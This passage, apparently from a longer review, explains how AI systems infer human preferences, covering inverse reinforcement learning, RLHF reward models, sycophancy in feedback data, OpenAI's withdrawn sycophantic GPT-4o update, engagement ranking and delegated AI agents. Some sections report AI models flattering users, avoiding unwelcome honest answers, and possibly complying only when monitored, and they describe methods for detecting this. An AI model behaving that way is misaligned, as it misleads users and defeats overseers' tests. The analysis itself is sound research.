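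These numbers are fairly weak support. With a margin of error of seven points, the human judges were close to evenly split. The walker was imaginary, so there was also no right answer, and the study shows only that the model's inferences resembled people's. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than resemblance to human judgments. Still, the study shows how an algorithm can infer that someone values the thing she chooses less often, for a reason most people would understand.

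This is possible because the model assumes that people's choices range from random to perfect, and that people never aim for what they want least. The model includes only the mistakes that the researchers built into it, so if Alice went into the shop to meet a friend, it would have to attribute her walk to something else.

### Goals that fit the same plan

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. John Rust extended McFadden's logit model in 1987 to people who plan ahead. In his version, the value of an action a in situation s is

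Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of the situation it leads to)

where r is the immediate reward and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the next period. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, just as in the ordinary logit model. Rawat and Rust show that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning arrived at the same formula independently. Economists explain the randomness as McFadden did, by what the researcher cannot see. The AI researchers instead give the person a direct preference for varying her actions, which seems less realistic but produces the same probabilities.

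Both fields therefore face the same difficulty, even if people are perfectly rational. The choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the Q values in each situation, and many combinations of immediate and future rewards produce the same differences. Suppose a student can take a one-year course or stay at home, which is worth 0, and ignore discounting for simplicity:

| | She wants the diploma | She enjoys the course |
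|---|---|---|
| Reward from attending | −2 | +3 |
| Reward from having the diploma | +5 | 0 |
| Total value of attending | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that she attends | 95% | 95% |
| Chance if the college stops awarding diplomas | 12% | 95% |

Her attendance this year fits both columns equally well. A college that picked the wrong column would badly misjudge the effect of dropping its diploma. Economists usually deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one option in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make false predictions.

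Varied evidence helps more here than it did in the canteen. Researchers have proved that they can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by observing the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. If the student also attends courses that award no diploma, she probably enjoys them. But the proof relies on the assumption that she plans rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises when the planner is also unknown, and no number of environments is guaranteed to solve it.

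With reasonable assumptions, the approach can be very useful. Google Maps researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, to learn how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and hills. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%, and believe this is the largest published use of the method. The method suits driving well because most travellers have a clear goal and plenty of practice. But if drivers avoid a pleasant road only because they have never heard of it, researchers who assume that drivers know their options will infer that they dislike it.

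### Whether AI should aim at preferences

Some critics think AI developers should aim at something other than preferences, even if they can infer preferences accurately. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the word "preferentist" for three common assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of many people. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may have no common scale. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone affected helps to negotiate. Under such standards, a tutoring system might refuse to write a pupil's essay even if the pupil strongly preferred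 that it did.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference data mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. Bernheim and Rangel allow some choices to be excluded, but deciding which ones requires a judgment about what is good for people. *Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises writing an AI system's values as plain text, because this leaves the system to interpret vague words. It proposes "thick" models of value, which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values.

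Knowing people's reasons can help a system deal with new situations. One shopper avoids leather shoes for the sake of animals, and another because leather makes her feet hot. Their past purchases may be identical, but only the first would object to a leather handbag. A preference model could handle this too if it included the right attributes, such as whether a product comes from an animal. Asking people for their reasons is a good way to find out which attributes to include.

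In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. But they drew their sample from papers that cited four influential works, most of them about training AI systems on human preferences, so preferences are probably less dominant in the field as a whole than in the sample.

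Preferences are a more practical target because researchers know how to collect them, fit models to them and test the predictions. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Negotiating standards for every role could also be slow, and parties who disagreed would probably have to vote or bargain, which would again depend on their preferences.

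The moral case for relying on preferences is that it leaves each person in charge of her own life. Edelman and colleagues want models that can tell legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. They suggest using distinctions that most people would recognise, and say this wouldn't impose any single idea of a good life. But such distinctions poorly protect people with unusual values, such as a hermit or someone who gives up a family for chess. A system that overrules a choice because it looks like an addiction will sometimes be right and sometimes enforce the tastes of the majority or of the company that built it.

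The critics are right that a person's choices can be poor evidence of what she cares about. That is a reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't by itself give anyone else the authority to decide for her. An assistant that orders lunch for the woman at the canteen could ask what she wants it to do on days when she craves cake, and why. If she has thought about it and still wants the cake, the assistant should order it.

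## How AI systems learn from human comparisons and clicks

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. AI developers therefore collect large numbers of these choices, as in a choice experiment, and use them to train language models to write the kind of answer people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a chatbot

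Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and has then practised on example answers written by people. The developer then takes three steps:

1. Language models write two answers to the same prompt, and a person, known as a labeller or annotator, picks the better one.
2. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The probability that a labeller picks answer A over answer B is assumed to be 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, or the logit model with two options.
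3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

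The reward model is usually a language model modified so that its last layer produces a single score. It represents each answer as a long list of numbers (4,096 in one fairly small model), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. To estimate the weights, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's and fits a logistic regression to the differences. An analyst could estimate part-worths from two-option choice tasks in the same way. The main difference is that developers usually adjust the rest of the network too, so the numbers that serve as attributes change during the fitting.

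*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) makes the link to economics explicit by treating the labeller as someone who maximises a random utility. Kallus warns that the inferred rewards can be wrong if the relationship between utility and choice doesn't follow a logistic curve, and proposes methods that don't assume a particular shape for the curve.

The third step can greatly exaggerate what labellers said. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for the ideal result of training:

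new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the language model gave answers A and B equally often before this training, and 60% of labellers prefer A. The reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of labellers who prefer it. If β is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. With a weak penalty, the model can therefore almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of labellers prefer.

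Errors in the reward model also matter more as training continues. Raheja and Pochhi describe a common pattern in which the score keeps rising as the language model moves away from its starting point, while the real quality of its answers rises at first and then falls. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on the same choice formula.

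### Differences from a conjoint study

In a conjoint study, the researcher varies each attribute separately, but in RLHF, language models write whole answers, so many features change at once. The answer about Ramaphosa differed from the other in its content, length and caution, so the choice doesn't show which of these the person liked. Thousands of comparisons can partly separate these features, but only if they don't always occur together, for example if some long answers are wrong and some short ones are right.

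The comparisons also don't include prices, so a developer can't convert scores into dollars and can only measure them relative to the noise in people's choices.

Labellers usually have no outside option either, so someone who thinks both answers are terrible must still pick one. The scores therefore don't show whether the best answer was any good, or whether the model should have declined to answer.

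Labellers also rarely live with the effects of an answer. A person who compares two explanations of a drug's side effects doesn't have to take the drug, and may not notice a mistake in the more fluent one. Economists would class this kind of choice as a stated preference. Users of LMArena, a website where visitors ask their own questions and vote between two models' answers, have more at stake, but they also usually vote before they can know whether the advice worked.

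### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose ten labellers compare answers A and B. Six slightly prefer A, which gives them 1 more unit of utility than B. The other four strongly prefer B, which gives them 3 more units than A. If they always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. But A's average utility is 0.6 units lower than B's (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6).

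Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the same choices can come from different strengths of preference. If the four had preferred B by only half a unit, all ten people would have made the same choices, but the average would have favoured A by 0.4.

Noise in the labellers' choices can improve the result, because people with weak preferences choose against them more often. If the labellers followed the logit formula, the six would pick A 73% of the time and the four would pick it 5% of the time. A would win only 46% of comparisons, so B would get the higher score. But this correction is unreliable. If the six preferred A by 2 units and the four preferred B by 4, A would win 54% of comparisons even though the average preference still favoured B.

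In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result that covers any continuous relationship between utility and choice. If people differ and the comparisons are anonymous, no method can reliably learn which answers have the highest average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already proved this for two types of people who choose without noise, as in the example, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang had proved it for people who follow the logit formula.

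What the standard methods learn instead is a ranking by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader who judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
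| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins slightly more comparisons, even though it has the lowest average utility and two of the three types would much rather have something else. The last row follows from the logit formula.

Borda counts also depend on which answers the developer compares, and even unlimited data would not remove this problem. An average marginal component effect similarly depends on the other profiles in a conjoint study. Shirali and colleagues estimated how different groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. They could alter the ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top choice for 136, just by changing how often each option appeared as an alternative.

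The highest average utility may not be the right goal for a developer. A would also win a majority vote against B, and many people consider majority rule fair. Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which their choices do not provide. Shirali and colleagues treat the average as the natural target but acknowledge that the choice of target is a social and political question. A developer who fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

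### What more answers from each person add

A 50–50 split between two answers can mean several things. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices can't tell these three apart:

| What lies behind the split | Two people disagree with each other | One person contradicts her earlier answer | People say "neither" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
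| Everyone picks one at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies the second case, and letting people abstain identifies the third. A developer might average out the noise in the first case, give different users different answers in the second, and ask users what they need in the third. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. It also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, but real labellers may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

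Repeated answers don't show how much people care. In the example with ten labellers, asking everyone twice would reveal two groups that consistently disagree, but not that one group's preference was three times as strong as the other's.

Asking people to choose among three answers can give information that pairwise comparisons don't. Suppose half of all readers prefer short summaries to medium ones and medium to long, while the other half prefer the reverse. Readers then split 50–50 on every pair of lengths, as they would if they chose at random. But when they choose from all three, none of them picks the medium summary, whereas a third would if they chose at random.

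This is why Cherapanamjeri and colleagues could recover correlations between options from best-of-three choices but not from pairs. They also showed that a developer does not need to ask about every possible set of three, because the number of sets needed grows roughly with the square of the number of answers rather than the cube. Chidambaram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hidden types of labeller in 2025. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they found that binary labels can mix up the preferences of different groups, and that separating them then requires further assumptions or richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons. A ranking still shows only the order of a person's preferences, so it would not reveal how strongly the four who wanted B felt.

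A developer can use the noise in people's choices to estimate how strong their preferences are. Shirali and colleagues show that if choices follow the logit formula, two comparisons from each labeller are enough to estimate how much the difference in utility varies between people, and to partly correct for it. The developer can do better with a label from every type of person on every pair. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one preferring A by 1 unit and the other preferring B by 3. If one labeller from each group judges the pair, both pick A 3.5% of the time and both pick B 25.6% of the time. The second outcome is about 7.4 times as common, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, which is the net preference for B (3 − 1).

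The researchers tried this with three simulated types of labeller, who liked long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average preference in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained only on unanimous choices agreed in 93.9%. But training only on unanimous choices discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such data and reliably finds the right answer must also discard them. They suggest that fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical. All these corrections share the logit model's weakness, because choices made carelessly look the same as choices made by a group that has only weak preferences.

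Response times might also help, because a quick choice often indicates a strong preference. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, found that adding response times helped a model predict the choices of people unlike those in its training data. They describe this as impossible with binary choices alone, but their proof covers a very simple one-layer network. If a new person's choices follow the paper's formula, an ordinary logit fitted to enough of them would recover that person's preferences. Response times may still be useful when a developer has only a few choices from each person, although labellers may also be slow because the answers are long or they were interrupted.

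### What the comparisons reward

A developer can analyse comparison data much as a market researcher analyses a conjoint study, by estimating which features make people choose an answer. An early example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), studied comparisons that Anthropic, an AI company, had collected to make its models more helpful. It described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression, which predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. This was evidence that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

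But users are often right, and then a good answer should agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for this by checking whether the user's claim was valid. Across three datasets, the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on these data therefore does not encourage flattery in general, but it may do so in some situations, depending on the subject, how open the user is to correction, and the instructions to labellers. Even a small tendency matters, because training can amplify it, just as it turned a 60% majority into 98%.

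Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found them automatically. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. A small neural network reduced these differences to 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair, and a language model described each feature in words. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for its length.

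People's choices between AI answers can reveal what they think about a value only if some of the answers differ on it, just as a conjoint study can measure only the attributes it varies. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 different models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers that deliberately reflected different values, so people could choose between, say, luxury and budget recommendations.

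| Source of the comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's data | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
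| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Nobody assigned these features at random, so the figures are correlations, not the causal effects that a conjoint experiment estimates. For example, the labellers' apparent dislike of sustainability is unlikely to reflect hostility to the environment, since three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

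The datasets also conflict. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in Anthropic's data. Developers often combine such datasets to fit one reward model, which then averages preferences that people expressed in very different settings.

On LMArena, many of the refusals that voters rejected were appropriate responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, when guessing would have scored 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases, and the score rose to 46.2% with no loss of general performance. The correction was probably sensible, but it replaced the voters' judgment with the researchers'. A government economist who believed in consumer sovereignty would want a reason to override people's choices, such as harm to others, and in many of these cases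 there was one.

Individual labellers differed most over formatting. Most people in Community Alignment preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adapting a model to each person's preference on this feature alone improved its predictions by up to about one percentage point on a standard measure. The gain is small, but adapting to someone's taste in formatting is much less risky than adapting to their politics.

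None of these analyses shows people's reasons. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and on request, which is hard to express by picking one of two answers. The descriptions averaged 40 words, and two people who coded them independently agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough.

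### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company says such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and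 each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

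OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed. The user test's failure is clearer. People had tried both versions and favoured the new one, which would ordinarily count as a revealed preference for it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person can enjoy one reassuring answer and still be worse off with an adviser who always agrees, but a rating of that answer measures only the enjoyment. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

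### Clicks as choices

Social media companies learn from choices on an even larger scale. Every time someone watches a video or scrolls past it, she chooses between that video, the next one and leaving the app. These choices use the viewer's own time and include an outside option, so in those respects they are better evidence than a labeller's comparisons. But people make them quickly and often regret them.

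*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a user with two selves, one impulsive and one that weighs up whether the time is well spent. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make the user happy, but it can observe only what she does.

In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a woman wants to watch five videos. Each is worth 3 units to her reflective self and takes up time worth 1 unit. Further videos are worth nothing to that self, but after each one there is some chance that her impulsive self starts another.

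| Chance of starting another video | Average number watched | Net value to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 24, if she opens the app | −9 |

If the platform makes its videos steadily harder to resist, her viewing time keeps rising until her reflective self realises that opening the app does more harm than good. She then deletes it, and her viewing time falls abruptly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their model can produce this pattern.

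More engagement can also mean that a user is better off. If the woman had wanted 13 videos and had only a 50% chance of starting each extra one, she would also have watched 14 on average, but with a net value of 25 instead of 1. A platform that looked only at the average could not distinguish the two cases. It might learn more by turning off autoplay and seeing what she does, or by asking her whether the time was well spent.

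The same researchers, with Jens Ludwig, later generalised the point in *The Inversion Problem*. They argue that developers often train an algorithm to predict behaviour when they want to know the mental state behind it. A recommendation system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to find out what people like. An algorithm that learns from radiologists' diagnoses may copy the mistakes they make when tired, although the hospital wants their considered judgment. To infer a mental state from behaviour, a developer needs a psychological model of how mental states produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't supply this model, so the developer has to justify it with other evidence.

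*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023, about 800 users of Twitter, now called X, judged posts that the site's ranking algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. The algorithm ranked posts largely by how likely the user was to engage with them. It showed more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side than the chronological feed did, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

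Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. This suggests that engagement reflected what they wanted reasonably well in general but poorly in politics, where people may reply to a post because it annoys them. The study covers only X at one time, and the platform has since changed its algorithm.

The researchers also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced the anger and hostility but may have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to rate posts from the other side lower. Some users might endorse that result, while others might think they ought to hear from their opponents. Ratings of individual posts can't show which view a user holds, since someone can dislike every post from the other side and still want a feed that includes some.

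## Telling an AI agent what you want and checking what it does

A reward model pools many people's choices, but an AI agent that books flights or shops for one person has to know what that person wants. It can learn this from their past choices or from their instructions. People can give instructions quickly, but they often leave something out. In an example from Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

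### Past choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries with known prizes and probabilities. Two choices were easy because one lottery was clearly better or paid far more on average, five were hard, and six tested for common inconsistencies. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

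The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received a person's first 13 choices, and another received only her instructions. Each person's bonus depended on a lottery that either she or an agent had picked, so people had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

| What the agent knew | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
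| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her past choices | 74% |

The advantage of past choices over instructions was statistically significant but small, at less than half a question out of 13. People often choose alike, so even the agent given no information about the person did fairly well, and giving it all 13 choices added only nine percentage points. Claude also did no better than a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, which was right 75% of the time when Ellis and Huang fitted it to the same choices.

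Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions when they came from the hard questions or the ones that tested for inconsistencies. Two easy choices worked less well, presumably because almost everyone answers easy questions the same way.

The test suited choice data well because the new easy and hard problems were variations on the old ones, and two were the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large. An instruction such as "never risk money I need for rent" can apply to situations unlike any the person has faced, but the experiment didn't include such situations.

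People seem to have written less useful instructions because they found their preferences hard to describe. The instructions Claude wrote from their choices were about as useful as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and people's own averaged 239. An agent could perhaps draft a description of what someone wants and ask her to correct it, though Ellis and Huang did not test this. The draft's quality would matter. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than people's own.

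Past choices helped most with people who often departed from expected utility theory, under which a person ranks gambles by their average utility. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so the theory implies she should choose the same prize both times. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four inconsistencies like this one in each person's choices, and three-quarters of people showed at least one. Each additional inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for past choices.

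The agent based on past choices was more accurate for 46% of people, the agent based on instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before making their new choices, people had picked which agent should decide for them. Among people whose agents didn't tie, 56% had picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance.

But luck must have decided many of these contests. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three out of 13 per person. If they disagree three times, one has to come out ahead even if both understand the person equally well, and people could hardly have predicted which. Their forecasts are better evidence that they misjudged the methods. Those who delegated to the agent that had their instructions expected it to do better than the other, but on average it did worse.

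A person can also give an agent both her past choices and instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference reflects how the two companies train their models, but they did not test this. In many real cases the instructions should take priority, because circumstances change. If the traveller now has a baby, her old bookings are a poor guide to what she wants.

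### From gambles to other decisions

Choices between small gambles reveal little about how people handle other risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk-taking from 579,114 people. For tests based on choices, mostly about money, they estimated a reliability of 0.25, so about three-quarters of the variation between people's scores was random error. Scores on two different tests of this kind had an average correlation of 0.20. Their correlation with other kinds of measure, such as how willing people say they are to take risks or how often they drink, was around 0.1 or lower.

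An agent that had inferred someone's attitude to risk from lotteries would be poor at predicting whether she would accept a risky operation or a tight flight connection. When people rated their own willingness to take risks, the reliability was 0.61. This supports asking them directly, although a person can give the same answer every year and still choose differently when faced with a real risk.

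Studies of other decisions also suggest that agents tend towards the typical answer. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) used more than 110,000 real choices by 1,000 Facebook users. GPT-4o chose between two pages that a user followed. A personalised version also received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. The paper reports that using such agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. Neither pick would be a mistake on its own, because the user followed both pages, but if an agent picks the more popular page every time, the user's choices will gradually become more like everyone else's.

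In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design agents that would answer for them, mostly in unfamiliar situations. The agents varied a lot in how well they matched the people they represented. They did best where people gave similar answers, which is where knowing the individual matters least. The paper also suggests that taking part in the design may lead people to trust an agent too much. That would weaken the case for having people correct an agent's draft, since they might approve a poor description because they had worked on it.

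### Detecting an agent's own preferences

An agent that knows what someone wants may still not act on it. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an agent that follows the person's preferences with probability α and its own the rest of the time. The probability that it chooses option x is

P(x) = α × u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) × v(x)/Σv

Here u(x) is the person's weight for option x and v(x) is the agent's own weight for it, as in Luce's formula. The sums run over the available options. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and the similarity between u and v the agent's alignment.

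Suppose the commuter from the earlier example lets an agent order for her. Her weights are 6 for coffee, 3 for tea and 1 for buying nothing. The agent's own weights for the same options are 1, 3 and 6, perhaps because its maker trained it to save money. The value of α is one half.

| | Coffee | Tea | Nothing | Odds of coffee against tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coffee or tea only** | | | | |
| Her preferences | 66.7% | 33.3% | | 2 |
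| The agent's own preferences | 25% | 75% | | 0.33 |
| What the agent does | 45.8% | 54.2% | | 0.85 |
| **Buying nothing also allowed** | | | | |
| Her preferences | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 |
| The agent's own preferences | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.33 |
| What the agent does | 35% | 30% | 35% | 1.17 |

Each set of preferences satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so the odds of coffee against tea under each set stay the same when the agent can also buy nothing. The agent's overall odds, however, rise from 0.85 to 1.17. When it follows its own preferences, it now usually buys nothing, so any drink it orders is more likely to reflect hers. Her preferences account for half of its orders when it has to buy a drink, and for 69% when it doesn't.

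If the researcher also knows the commuter's own choice probabilities, this shift is enough to calculate α. Write a for the agent's probabilities and h for hers, with a 3 when all three options are available and a 2 when only the drinks are:

1. Measure the shift in the agent's choices: a₃(coffee) × a₂(tea) − a₃(tea) × a₂(coffee) = 0.35 × 0.542 − 0.30 × 0.458 ≈ 0.052.
2. Make the same calculation with the agent's choices from three options and hers from two. This gives 0.35 × 0.333 − 0.30 × 0.667 ≈ −0.083.
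3. Make it again with her choices from three options and the agent's from two. This gives 0.60 × 0.542 − 0.30 × 0.458 ≈ 0.188.
4. Divide the first result by the sum of the other two: α = 0.052/0.104 = 0.5.

The researcher can then remove her share from the agent's choices. For coffee, (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.60)/0.5 = 0.10, and the same calculation gives 0.30 for tea and 0.60 for nothing. These are the agent's own weights of 1, 3 and 6, divided by ten.

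What a researcher can learn depends on the data:

- **Her choices are known, and the agent's differ from them.** The researcher can recover α and both sets of weights, apart from their scale.
- **Her choices are known, and the agent's match them.** The agent may share her preferences, or it may have different ones and always defer to hers. In the first case a small fall in α would do no harm. In the second it could be costly.
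- **Only the agent's choices are known.** If they violate IIA and there are at least four options, the researcher can nearly always recover both sets of weights, but not which set is hers. An α of 0.75 looks the same as an α of 0.25. The last step of the method also fails when α is exactly one half, as in the example.

An agent might defer to people only when it is being watched, so Suleymanov suggests comparing its compliance in a monitored test with its compliance in ordinary use. The researcher would need to know the person's weights from the test, because otherwise an agent that went from following that person 90% of the time to 10% could look unchanged.

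In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose tasks and then carry them out. They found that the models had stable preferences and tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The paper uses "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

Shifting odds don't prove that an agent has preferences of its own. Suleymanov's formula is a mixed logit with two types, so an agent that perfectly served a couple with different tastes would produce the same pattern. People's choices often violate IIA too, as with the red and blue buses, and an agent that copied them faithfully would also violate it. A researcher can avoid this second problem by giving the agent the choices of an invented person who follows Luce's formula exactly. Suleymanov's formula also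 implies that every suitable pair of menus should give the same α. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the formula doesn't fit the agent's choices.

An agent may also misunderstand which options a request covers. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal. The agent may rank papers exactly as she does but count more of them as economics. Kops and Tsakas also show that all of an agent's recommendations can fit a person's preferences even though its underlying ranking differs from theirs.

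The layout of a page can also affect what an agent chooses. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fitted a choice model to the purchases of an AI shopping agent. In September 2025, being in the first row of results multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 1.9, and an "overall pick" badge multiplied them by about nine. Telling the agent to ignore position lowered the first-row effect only to 1.5. When the instructions also told it to prioritise price, the effect of the badge fell to about 1.3. Adding a product can move the others around the page, so a researcher who didn't randomise positions could mistake an effect of position for a hidden goal.

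### Trade-offs in medical decisions

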